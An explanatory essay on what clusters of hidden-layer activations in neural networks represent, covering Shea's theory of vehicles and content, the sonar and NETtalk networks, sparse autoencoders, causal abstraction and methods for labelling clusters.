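# What a cluster of hidden-layer activations represents: vehicles, proximal features and distal properties

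## What are vehicles, proximal features and distal properties?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, a sound or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the connections between the units until most of the outputs are correct. Researchers who measure the activity inside a trained network often find that inputs of one kind produce similar patterns, and they tend to name such a group of patterns after something in the world, such as vowels, dogs or metal objects. Philosophers of mind have long asked what makes a name like this correct, or more than a convenient label, when it is applied to states of the brain. The question now has practical importance in interpretability research, the branch of computer science that studies how trained networks produce their outputs.

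A name such as "the metal cluster" involves three things. The first is a state inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle of representation. The second is a pattern in the input that activates this state. This pattern is a proximal feature, because it reaches the network directly. The third is a property of the object behind the input, such as being metal. This property is distal, because the network has contact with it only through the input. A vehicle's content is what it represents, and this content determines whether a given activation is correct or mistaken.

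### Hidden layers and activation space

In the simplest design, activity runs one way through the network. Input units hold the numbers that describe the input, output units hold the result, and the units between them form one or more hidden layers. Each unit has an activation, which is a number. A hidden unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight, or strength, of their connection and adds up the products. Most networks then modify the sum, for instance by mapping it to a value between 0 and 1 or by setting it to zero below some threshold. The weights start at random values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Connectionism*. A training procedure called backpropagation then compares the output for each example with the desired output and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The trainer specifies the desired outputs but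 not what the hidden units should respond to, so anyone who wants to know what they respond to has to examine them after training.

Take an invented layer of two hidden units, U and V, with three input units feeding it. U adds the first two input numbers and ignores the third; V copies the third and ignores the others. Four inputs then give these activations:

| Input | Input numbers | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
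| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Each row gives a point in the layer's activation space, a plane with U's activation on one axis and V's on the other. As inputs, A and B are 1.07 apart, and A and C are 1.13 apart. In activation space, A and B are only 0.14 apart, while A and C are still 1.13 apart. The four points form two clusters, A with B and C with D. An output unit that subtracts V from U would give 0.9 and 0.7 for one pair and −0.7 and −0.5 for the other, so nearby points produce similar outputs in the next layer.

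A layer of *n* units has an activation space of *n* dimensions, and the formula for distance is the same however large *n* is. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, describes how to plot the points by freezing the network's weights, running the training examples through again, recording the hidden activations that each one produces, and computing the distance between every pair. After training, the points often gather in fairly distinct groups. A standard example is NETtalk, which Terry Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text. Its training targets were individual speech sounds, yet the hidden patterns for vowels lay apart from those for consonants. The difference lay in the pattern across all the hidden units, and no single unit stood for "vowel". Researchers disagree about whether clusters, rather than single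 units or directions in the space, do the representing.

### The sonar network

In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988), R. Paul Gorman and Sejnowski reported training a network to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a roughly cylindrical rock. The description of their data set, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, lists 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rock. The sonar sent out a chirp of rising frequency, and each echo became a list of 60 numbers between 0 and 1. Each number gives the energy in one frequency band over a period of time, which is later for higher frequencies because the chirp reached them later. The echoes come from many angles, spanning 90 degrees for the cylinder and 180 degrees for the rock.

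The network had 60 input units, one for each number, and two output units, one for "cylinder" and one for "rock". Gorman and Sejnowski tried it without a hidden layer and with a single hidden layer of 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 units, and trained each version for 300 passes through its training set. In one series of experiments, they divided the echoes at random into 13 sets of 16, trained on 12 sets and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every echo had been tested. With 12 hidden units, the network correctly classified 99.8% of its training echoes and 84.7% of the test echoes. Without a hidden layer, it correctly classified 77.1% of the test echoes.

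They suspected that some random splits had left certain angles out of the training set. Because the data lacked detailed records of the angles, for another series they grouped the echoes by the distance between their lists of 60 numbers, then split each group between a training set and a test set of 104 echoes each. (These were groups of inputs, not clusters in the hidden layer.) The version with 12 hidden units now classified 90.4% of the test echoes correctly, compared with 73.1% for the version without a hidden layer. Even the version with two hidden units, whose activation space is a plane like the one for U and V, classified 85.7% correctly.

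The vehicle in this network is a region of the hidden layer's activation space. The output units compute their activations from the hidden layer alone, so the space divides into a part where the "cylinder" unit is more active and a part where the "rock" unit is. Almost all the cylinder echoes used in training produce activations in the "cylinder" part, whether those activations form one cluster or several. One could describe the boundaries of this region using only the activations of the twelve hidden units, without mentioning sonar or metal.

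The proximal feature is an echo profile, a certain shape in the list of 60 energies. An object's echo changes with the angle at which the sound strikes it, so the profiles that activate the region probably vary, perhaps so much that no simple description covers them all.

The candidate distal property is being a metal cylinder, but the data don't settle this either. Both objects were roughly cylindrical, so that rough shape alone could not have distinguished them, and "metal" fits the training examples as well as "metal cylinder" does. The names of the data files use a more specific label, "mines", for the cylinder echoes. Philosophers have proposed several theories of why the content should be a distal property rather than the profile.

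### Metal or echo profile

The network receives only the 60 numbers, so it can track metal only through them. Suppose a boulder returned the same 60 numbers as the cylinder. The hidden activations would be identical and the network would output "cylinder". If the content of the active region is *metal cylinder*, this is a misrepresentation, because the vehicle is active but no metal cylinder is present. If the content is *echo with such-and-such a profile*, there is no misrepresentation, because the echo did have that profile.

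The two descriptions also lead to different expectations about new cases, although both fit the training data equally well. If the network detects metal, it should respond to the cylinder from an unfamiliar angle or half buried in mud, and it should not respond to a plastic drum. If it detects an echo profile, it should miss the cylinder whenever the angle or the mud changes the echo enough, and it should respond to the drum if the drum's echo has the right shape.

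The published results give some evidence that resemblance between profiles mattered a good deal. Balancing the echoes raised the 12-unit network's test score by nearly six percentage points, even though it had only 104 training examples instead of 192. The cylinder was metal in both splits, but balancing changed how closely the test echoes resembled the training echoes. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which only compares profiles and gives a new echo the label of the most similar stored one, was right 82.7% of the time on the same data. Three trained listeners scored between 88% and 97%, though they may have used information in the raw sound that was lost in the 60 numbers. These results do not rule out *metal* as the content, since a vehicle may represent a property that it indicates imperfectly, but a high test score does not establish it either.

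In a much-repeated story, which Shea retells from the philosopher Andy Clark, a network learned to detect a proximal feature that was unrelated to the distal property outside the training data. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute trained the network to pick out photographs that contained camouflaged tanks, but it failed badly on a new batch of pictures. The photographs with tanks had been taken in the morning and those without in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. The researchers never published the failure, so the story is an anecdote, not a documented result. It still illustrates a proxy, which is a feature that occurs with the distal property in the training data but can occur without it.

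The story also illustrates the difference between carrying information and representing. A state carries information about anything it reliably varies with, so on the original photographs the network's activations carried information about tanks, the light and the time of day. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses "representation" for a state that also has the function of encoding something to drive appropriate behaviour. A correlation alone does not give a state that function.

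### Two senses of "feature"

Interpretability researchers talk about "features" more often than "representations", and they use "feature" for both vehicles and contents. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), Iwan Williams collected examples of this ambiguity from two influential papers.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses "feature" for both vehicles and contents. The paper studies image classifiers neuron by neuron and traces circuits, which are small sets of units together with the weights that join them. Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", and since weights only join parts of a network, a feature here is a vehicle. Elsewhere they mention neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads". Heads are parts of dogs, so here a feature is a content. Nelson Elhage and colleagues lean towards contents in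 their 2022 paper on superposition, the hypothesis that networks fit more features into a layer than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Their ideal neuron fires only for "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", which is a content. But they also count curve detectors as features, and a curve detector is a vehicle because it is part of the network.

Researchers still use "feature" in both senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions in activation space and circuit components among the possible meanings of "feature". These are all internal units that a researcher can intervene on. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses "features" to mean human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode.

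Readers can usually tell from context which sense a writer intends, but the two senses raise different questions. Questions about vehicles include which layer contains the curve detectors, and whether a single neuron or a direction across many neurons carries a given content. A question about content, to take Williams's example, is whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. Vehicles and contents need not correspond one to one. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they found no subtle property shared by cats and cars that would explain this. The neuron counts as one feature if features are neurons, but as three if features are the things a neuron responds to.

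Distinguishing vehicle from content does not separate the proximal from the distal. Williams defines content as something external to the model, and both a furry texture in a photograph and the dog itself fit that definition. Olah and colleagues remark that people who argue about what neurons respond to lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". The texture corresponds to the echo profile in the sonar case, and the object to the cylinder. A photograph of a fur coat might well activate either kind of neuron, but the activation would be a mistake only if the neuron were a dog detector.

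## How are clusters found, and are they what does the representing?

Researchers can see the clusters in a layer of two units by plotting its activations on paper. They can't plot a layer of twelve units this way, such as the one in the sonar network, so they use cluster analysis, a calculation that sorts the activations into groups. Cluster analysis does not establish that the groups play any part in how the network works. Philosophers who regard clusters as vehicles need a further argument for that, and others have proposed different vehicles for the same networks.

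### How cluster analysis works

The analysis starts from the points that the samples produce in activation space and the distance between each pair of them. For points *h* and *k* in a layer of *n* units, the usual measure is the straight-line distance:

√((h₁ − k₁)² + … + (hₙ − kₙ)²)

A grouping rule then turns the distances into clusters. One common rule builds a tree from the bottom up. It joins the two closest points into a group, then keeps joining the closest points or groups until only one group remains. In the invented layer with units U and V, inputs A and B join at a distance of 0.14, and so do C and D. The two pairs join at 0.85 if the rule measures between the nearest members of each group, or at 1.13 if it measures between the farthest. To get clusters, the researcher cuts the tree at a chosen distance. A cut between 0.14 and 0.85 leaves two clusters, while a cut below 0.14 leaves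 four separate points.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg built a tree of this kind for NETtalk. As Shea describes it, they paired each training sample with its closest neighbour in the hidden layer, grouped the pairs with their nearest pairs, and so on up the tree. The tree showed a broad division between vowels and consonants and some finer divisions between phonetic types. The output units coded features of pronunciation, such as voicing, place of articulation and vowel height, so each speech sound was a pattern over several units. Vowels and consonants differ in such features, so training on these targets probably helped to separate them in the hidden layer.

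In 1990 Jeffrey Elman reported a more elaborate arrangement in recurrent networks he had trained to predict the next word in a text. The hidden layer of a recurrent network receives its own previous activations along with the current word, so earlier words can influence the prediction. Each word entered the network as a binary code that carried no information about its meaning or part of speech. After training, the activations for nouns lay apart from those for verbs. Among the nouns, animate ones lay apart from inanimate ones, and among the animate nouns, words for humans lay apart from words for animals. Training on prediction probably produced this arrangement because a word's category affects which words tend to follow it. The clusters might therefore stand for kinds of thing or only for patterns of word use, and cluster analysis cannot show which.

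### Choices that change the clusters

The result of a cluster analysis depends on the samples. Suppose that the researcher leaves the weights unchanged but adds two samples to A, B, C and D, one with activations of 0.7 for U and 0.4 for V, the other with 0.5 and 0.6. Both points lie in the gap between the old clusters, so neighbouring points along the line are now at most 0.28 apart. A rule that measures the distance between clusters by their nearest members now gives four groups below a height of 0.28 and one above it, and no longer gives two at any height.

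The clusters also depend on how distance is measured. Researchers often compare activations by the angle between them, as seen from the point where all activations are zero. For example, the point (0.2, 0.1) is 0.14 from (0.1, 0.2) in a straight line and 0.67 from (0.8, 0.4), so it belongs with (0.1, 0.2). By angle, it belongs with (0.8, 0.4), because those two points lie in the same direction and (0.1, 0.2) is 37 degrees away.

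Even with straight-line distance, the scale of each unit affects which clusters are found. Suppose a hidden unit sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums alone. Multiplying all the weights into the unit by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten doesn't change the network's outputs. But the unit's activations then spread over a range ten times as wide and may dominate the distances in the layer. Two networks that always give the same outputs can therefore have different clusters.

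No general rule gives the correct number of clusters. Shea accepts this and allows that clusters may have vague borders, which he thinks is harmless as long as some cases are clear. His procedure does settle some other choices about how to cluster. It uses only training samples that the finished network classifies correctly, and it groups points that are close to every other member of their cluster and far from points outside it, relative to the overall spread.

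### Shea's case for clusters

Modellers such as Sejnowski and Rosenberg used clusters to understand their networks without claiming that clusters were vehicles. Shea made that claim in the second chapter of his 2003 thesis, which is the source of the details here. The published version is *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea, 2007).

He begins from the sceptical view that neural networks have enough capacity to fit their training data and that nothing more general can be said about how they work. In one sense the weights explain everything, since they determine the response to every input. But two networks with the same design and training samples usually end up with quite different weights if they started from different random values or were trained on the samples in a different order. A list of weights therefore cannot explain what the two networks have in common when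 both succeed.

Shea therefore sets four requirements for a description of the vehicles:

1. It should abstract from particular weights and patterns of activation.
2. It should still capture something in the network that could be the mechanism by which the network performs its task.
3. It should be able to apply to other networks trained on the same task.
4. It should help to explain why a network responds correctly to samples outside its training set.

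Shea says the usual practice was to treat each hidden unit as a vehicle. An investigator looked for what the samples that most activated a unit had in common, and called it a "microfeature". The content of a whole activation pattern was then a combination of microfeatures, weighted by how active each unit was. Shea objects that microfeatures are often long disjunctions, unlike anything people ordinarily think about, and that adding or removing one unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer. Different networks rarely share microfeatures, so the third requirement fails, and it is unclear how a list of microfeatures could explain success with new samples. He adds that the method would assign contents to an untrained network with random weights, since some samples will activate each of its units too, although there is no reason to think its states represent anything.

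That last objection may also count against clusters. Random weights tend to send similar inputs to nearby points, so an untrained layer may contain clusters if the inputs already fall into groups. Shea can exclude these because he counts only clusters of correctly classified samples in a network that has learned its task. An advocate of single units could adopt the same restriction.

Shea's positive argument for treating clusters as the vehicles is based on how networks process new samples. A new sonar echo is encoded as a list of 60 numbers that was not in the training data, and it produces a pattern of activation that may never have occurred before. Yet in several networks that Shea cites, new samples produced activations inside existing clusters. If clusters are the vehicles, the network does the same thing with the new sample as it did with the old ones. Modellers have also encouraged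 clustering during training to improve performance on new samples, and they have attributed some failures on new samples to the absence of clusters. For Shea, a cluster has content only if new samples fall into it because they share some property with the training samples, and only if this property matters to the task.

These findings support the view that the layout of the hidden layer matters to generalisation, but they do not show that clusters in particular are the vehicles. A new point that lies near old points in activation space also has nearly the same activation as they do on every unit, and nearly the same position along every direction. The next layer could depend on any of these.

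Shea's proposal has a modest version and a radical one. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the patterns of activation at the centres of clusters, and every other pattern counts as a combination of these. In the radical version, all patterns within a cluster count as the same vehicle, much as a digital computer might treat any voltage up to 1.4 volts as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1. The comparison is inexact, because a pattern's position within its cluster can affect later layers. Where it does, Shea adds a lower level of vehicles. For example, clusters for dogs and cats might lie within a larger cluster for mammals.

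Because activations in recurrent networks change from step to step, Shea replaces clusters with attractors, which are patterns that the activity tends to settle into, or with principal components, the few directions that account for most of its variation. A vehicle can then be a process that unfolds over time. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, again locates representations in patterns of activation across a layer rather than in single units, but that claim alone is compatible with several alternatives to clusters.

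### Distance and the next layer

Clusters have a special claim to be vehicles, in Shea's view, because of what happens in the next layer. A unit there with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ receives the sum *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ. For two points *h* and *k*, these sums differ by:

w₁(h₁ − k₁) + … + wₙ(hₙ − kₙ)

The difference between two points' weighted sums is at most the distance between the points multiplied by √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Points that are close enough must therefore produce similar sums, whatever the weights are. The training task is to bring samples with the same label together in the output layer, and Shea argues that a hidden layer makes progress towards this by bringing their points together earlier.

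Points that are far apart can also be treated the same. An output unit that subtracts V from U receives 0.2 from both (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1), which are 0.85 apart. It receives −0.05 from (0.3, 0.35), which is only 0.25 away from (0.3, 0.1), so a cut-off at zero would separate these two nearby points. Shea grants that the weights can make a network treat distant points alike, and claims only that nearby points are guaranteed similar treatment whatever the weights. But a trained network's behaviour depends on the particular weights it has.

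He suggests a refinement that answers much of this objection, which is to measure the gap between two points by the difference it makes to the next layer. Many output units convert their summed input into an activation between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. On the standard curve, a rise in the sum from 4 to 6 moves the activation only from 0.982 to 0.998, whereas a rise half as large, from −0.5 to 0.5, moves it from 0.38 to 0.62. Rescaling a hidden unit and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate also leaves this measure unchanged.

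Shea calls the refinement "processing topography analysis" and sketches one way to carry it out. For every point in the activation space, including points that no sample has produced, the researcher works out how much a small step away from it changes the next layer. The researcher marks the places where this change exceeds a threshold, and adjusts the threshold until the marks divide the space into roughly as many regions as there were clusters. Clusters that share a region become candidates for merging, and a cluster that crosses a border becomes a candidate for splitting.

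Shea proposed this as an idea to test and did not report testing it. When deciding whether to merge or split clusters, he would also consider whether the resulting clusters could have simple contents. This is awkward because a vehicle should be described without mentioning what it represents, and here the supposed content helps determine which activations belong to the vehicle.

### Single units and polytopes

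Single units have a better claim to be vehicles than Shea's criticism of microfeatures suggests. Most networks apply their non-linear step to each unit separately, which gives the axes of activation space a role in the computation that other directions lack. Some units also respond consistently to one recognisable thing. Olah and colleagues, for example, describe units that detect curves. Shea mentions modellers who plotted the activations of one hidden unit at a time and took the groupings they found to show what the unit represented. He regards this as a special case of cluster analysis, which works when a cluster happens to line up with a single unit. In other networks, two or more hidden units respond almost identically to the same samples, and it is simpler to count them as one vehicle. Conversely, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, so a single unit seems to have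 several contents.

In 2016 Feraz Azhar proposed that the vehicles are polytopes, which are regions of activation space with flat sides. The sonar network illustrates how such regions can arise. If both output units apply the same rising function to their sums, the "cylinder" unit is the more active one whenever its sum is larger. Write *c*₁ to *c*₁₂ for the weights into the "cylinder" unit and *r*₁ to *r*₁₂ for the weights into the "rock" unit. Leaving aside any constant that the units add, the border between the two regions consists of the points where:

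(c₁ − r₁)h₁ + … + (c₁₂ − r₁₂)h₁₂ = 0

This equation describes a flat surface that cuts the twelve-dimensional space in two. Its position depends only on the weights, so the researcher does not have to choose samples, a measure of distance or a number of clusters. Every possible activation on either side belongs to one of the two regions, including activations far from any that training produced.

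Regions drawn this way can be too coarse or too fine. The echoes of the cylinder from different angles might form several clusters within the single "cylinder" region. In a network with one output unit for each speech sound, the borders would separate one sound from another, but nothing would distinguish the border between vowels and consonants from the rest. If the hidden layer made that division, only the positions of the samples would show it.

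### Structural resemblance

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold that the arrangement of activations as a whole does the representing, with relations between internal states corresponding to relations between the things represented. For example, if people judge orange to be between red and yellow, then in a network that represents colours this way, the activations for orange should lie between those for red and yellow. A list of separate clusters leaves this order out. Shea uses the distances between points to pick out vehicles, but does not treat them as part of what a vehicle represents.

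Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches by training networks to categorise colours and faces. One colour network had three hidden units and sorted spectra of reflected light into five colours. Across a broad range of colour networks, the hidden activations were arranged consistently, and the arrangement matched the relations in human colour judgements. In the face networks, the relations between categories varied from one network to another and did not always reflect an intuitive idea of facial similarity.

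Townsend takes the colour results as support for structural resemblance. The face results suggest that this support does not extend to every task. They are easier to reconcile with the view that clusters do the representing, because different networks can apparently sort the same faces without placing the same categories near each other. Even with colour, a match between two arrangements does not show that the later layers use that match. To show that they do, someone would have to change the distances between activations and see whether the outputs changed accordingly.

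### Directions and sparse autoencoders

A layer that registers many properties at once may need a very large number of clusters. Ten independent yes-or-no properties of a scene, for example, have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. If each combination produces its own cluster, no single cluster corresponds to any one of the ten properties. With ten directions, the layer can register each property by how far an activation extends along one direction, whatever the values of the other nine properties.

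Shea anticipates part of this problem. If some clusters are sums of others, he counts only the basic ones as primitive vehicles and suggests using principal components to find them. He also warns that many sets of axes can describe the same points equally well, so most of the chosen components should correspond to regions that clusters occupy. Under the superposition hypothesis, choosing axes is even harder, because a layer can use more directions than it has units if those directions are almost at right angles to one another.

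A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on activations recorded from the first. It learns a large set of directions *d*₁ to *d*ₘ and rewrites each activation approximately as a sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Training favours sums in which almost all the coefficients *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are zero. Researchers then examine the inputs that give a coefficient a high value and use them to label the corresponding direction. The formula resembles the modest version of Shea's proposal, which also treats an activation as a combination of standard patterns, but an autoencoder's directions need not pass through the centre of any cluster.

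The directions found depend partly on the researcher's choices. Williams and colleagues discuss feature splitting, in which different settings yield more or fewer directions with finer or coarser contents, and note that researchers have no principled way to choose among the results. Deciding where to cut a tree of clusters poses much the same problem.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that chance also affects the list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), they trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. For one large autoencoder, with about 131,000 directions, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The model may still use a direction that appears with only one seed, but the direction's appearance on the list is weak evidence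 of this.

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single correct division into parts. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different divisions to suit different purposes. This is a sensible policy for research, but it creates a problem for theories of content. Whether an activation is a mistake depends on which vehicle is active and what it represents. If two equally useful divisions give different answers, there may be no fact about whether the network has misrepresented anything.

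### Causal abstraction

Cluster analysis and sparse autoencoders both start from recorded activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, instead start from an algorithm that the network might implement, and look for parts of the network that play the role of the algorithm's intermediate steps. The network implements the algorithm if changing those parts has the same effects as changing the corresponding steps.

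Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether a network follows it, a researcher can run an input in which the first pair does not match and record the activations that are supposed to register this. The researcher then inserts those activations while the network processes an input in which both pairs match, for which the output is normally "yes". If the activations are the vehicle for the first check, the output should change to "no", because the algorithm would give that answer if someone changed the result of its first check.

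In an earlier study of a network trained on this task, Geiger and his co-workers could not find sets of hidden units that matched the algorithm's steps. They succeeded after rotating the axes of the layer's activation space, which means describing the same points by their positions along new axes set at an angle to the old ones. This is good evidence that the vehicles in that network are not single units or groups of them, but it is not evidence against clusters, because rotation leaves the straight-line distances between points unchanged.

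The result suggests that a vehicle can be larger than a cluster. In the simplest case, the layer would have four clusters, one for each combination of results from the two checks. The state "first pair matches" would include two of them, which might lie far apart because they differ on whether the second pair matches. Geiger and colleagues mention Shea's view that vehicles are something like sets of points in activation space, and suggest that, for rotations and similar changes of axes, these could be sets separated from the rest by a flat boundary.

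Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit whose vehicles cannot be sets of points. One component computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Another registers whether the first pair matches, but does not affect the answer. The circuit still counts as implementing the algorithm under a redescription more complicated than a rotation. However, altering the result of the first check requires replacing the function that a component computes, not just changing an activation. They conclude that the vehicle in such a case would have to be an operation on the circuit. They acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit really follows the algorithm.

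A mathematical result strengthens this doubt. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and others proved in 2025 that if any redescription is allowed, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, provided the network is large enough and meets a few other conditions. An unrestricted search for vehicles would therefore always succeed. Most interpretability research permits only linear redescriptions, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a step of an algorithm required a nonlinear one, but they cite small recurrent networks that did. Those networks memorised sequences of symbols, storing each symbol as the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude.

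Geiger and colleagues accept even complicated redescriptions as implementations in a minimal sense, but they think a useful explanation must also propose vehicles that help predict what the network will do with inputs no one has yet examined. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear methods to locate the steps of algorithms in language models, then used those steps to predict the models' behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task. Shea's fourth requirement relies on the same kind of evidence. By this standard, whether clusters are vehicles may depend on the network. They are plausible vehicles in a network that sorts inputs into a few exclusive categories, as the sonar network does. Where a layer registers many independent properties, directions or sets of clusters are better candidates.

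### Do outside samples make the vehicles partly external?

A cluster consists of points that come from samples outside the network. Two networks trained on different samples could happen to end up with identical weights. They would then respond identically to every input, but Shea's procedure would plot different points for each and might find different clusters. If it did, the networks would have different vehicles despite working in exactly the same way.

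Shea accepts a moderate version of this consequence. One can divide an activation space into regions of nearby points in indefinitely many ways, and each division truly describes the network's mechanism. The training samples show which division connects with the network's task, but one can then describe its regions purely by their position in activation space. External facts therefore help to decide which activations count as the same vehicle, but the activations themselves are inside the network. Shea thinks it unlikely that vehicles could extend into the environment, because they are supposed to explain how a system's internal mechanism produces its behaviour. He does not rule out an intermediate view, on which outside factors also determine how to divide the system into parts.

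This dependence on samples is a problem only for some explanations. The weights and the input are enough to explain why one of the twin networks gives a particular output. But an explanation of why the network is reliable with new samples has to mention the training samples, because its success depends on what the two have in common. Other methods involve outside samples too. A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations that a chosen body of text or images produces, and researchers who insert activations from one input into another have to choose the inputs. Single units, and polytopes whose borders come from the weights, do not depend on samples in this way. But to find out which of them matter for the network's task, a researcher still has to look at how the network responds to particular inputs.

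## How do interpreters find what a cluster currently responds to?

An interpreter who has found a cluster can read the inputs that fall into it, synthesise an input that activates it, calculate which parts of an input contribute most, or have a language model write a label and then test the label's predictions. Researchers developed most of these methods for single units and directions. The methods also work for clusters if closeness to the cluster's centre takes the place of a unit's activation. For a cluster with centre *m*, one can use the score

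s(x) = −‖h(x) − m‖

where *h*(*x*) is the hidden activation that input *x* produces and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The score is zero at the centre and falls as the activation moves away from it.

### Reading the members and their neighbours

The simplest method is to list the inputs whose activations lie in the cluster and look for a property they share. The interpreter then lists the inputs whose activations lie nearest to the cluster but outside it. A property that these inputs also have cannot distinguish the cluster. The result is a short description in words.

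Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did this on a large scale with the language model BERT. BERT produces a separate activation for each occurrence of a word, so one word can fall into different clusters in different sentences. The team took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and sorted each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators then read the words in 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer, along with the sentences they came from. They judged 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful and used 174 different labels.

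The annotators used a lenient standard, counting a cluster as meaningful if they could find any linguistic relation among its words, even a shared ending or position in the sentence. Their agreement on this question was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The annotators also compared clusters with their siblings, the clusters they would join next in the tree. In one pair of siblings, both clusters consisted of decimal numbers, but the first contained percentages, as in "9.6%", and the second contained sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Someone who read only the first cluster might have called it "decimal numbers", which describes every member but also the members of its sibling.

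A reader can easily choose the wrong description of a cluster without seeing the surrounding text. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) sorted activations from code models into 350 clusters and asked GPT-4o to label them. When their prompts left out the lines of code, GPT-4o labelled the symbol "<" an opening bracket, although the symbol expressed a constraint on data types in those lines.

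*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) applied clustering to nine language models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Its method leaves an activation outside every cluster if too few others lie near it. At the median, only 45% of tokens (words or pieces of words) belonged to a cluster, so even perfect labels would describe less than half of the activations. A language model classed 45.7% of the Llama clusters as semantic and 45.1% as syntactic, compared with 39.8% and 53.2% of the Qwen clusters. These figures are hard to compare with the 87.1% for BERT, because the labeller was not a person and was given a different question.

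### The interpretability illusion

Interpreters usually study a single unit or direction by ranking inputs by activation and reading the top ten or so. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT's final layer with sentences from four datasets. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and cases. Each dataset on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings had nothing in common.

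Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the top-example sets for randomly chosen directions in activation space. A pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that neuron or direction.

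Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the layout of the activation space. The four datasets occupy largely separate regions, and within each region similar sentences lie near one another. The sentences farthest along any direction within a dataset are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other. The pattern the annotator notices may belong to a local cluster at the edge of that dataset.

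This explanation is fairly favourable to clusters, since it implies that nearby points have something in common. But a cluster's label, like a neuron's, describes the inputs the researcher happened to use, and other kinds of sentences might produce activations in the same region. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

### Synthesising an input

Researchers who work on image networks often construct an example instead of searching for one. They start with random pixels, calculate how the score would change with each pixel, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. Each step replaces *x* with

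x + η∇s(x)

where ∇*s*(*x*) lists the rate at which the score changes with each pixel and η sets the size of the step. The procedure, known as feature visualisation, yields an image that the interpreter then has to describe. It does not depend on a choice of dataset, so it avoids one source of the interpretability illusion. Text is harder to synthesise this way because there are no small steps from one word to another.

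The main danger is that the synthesised image may be unlike anything the network normally receives. In the sonar network, the same procedure would produce a list of 60 energies, an echo that perhaps no real object would return. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built circuits into networks that made the visualisations show arbitrary patterns, unrelated to how the networks behaved on natural images. They also found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks process synthesised images very differently from natural ones. A clear picture of a dog's head therefore does not establish that dogs' heads activate the cluster in photographs.

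### Dividing the activation among parts of the input

Attribution methods start from one input and estimate how much each part of it contributed to a number that the network computes. That number can be an output, a unit's activation or the closeness score *s*. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, compares the input *x* with a baseline *b*, such as a black image or a list of zeros. If *F* is the number to explain, the contribution of part *i* is:

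Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The integral is the average rate at which *F* changes with part *i* as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to *x*. Multiplying it by *xᵢ* − *bᵢ* gives that part's share of the change in *F*, and all the shares add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*).

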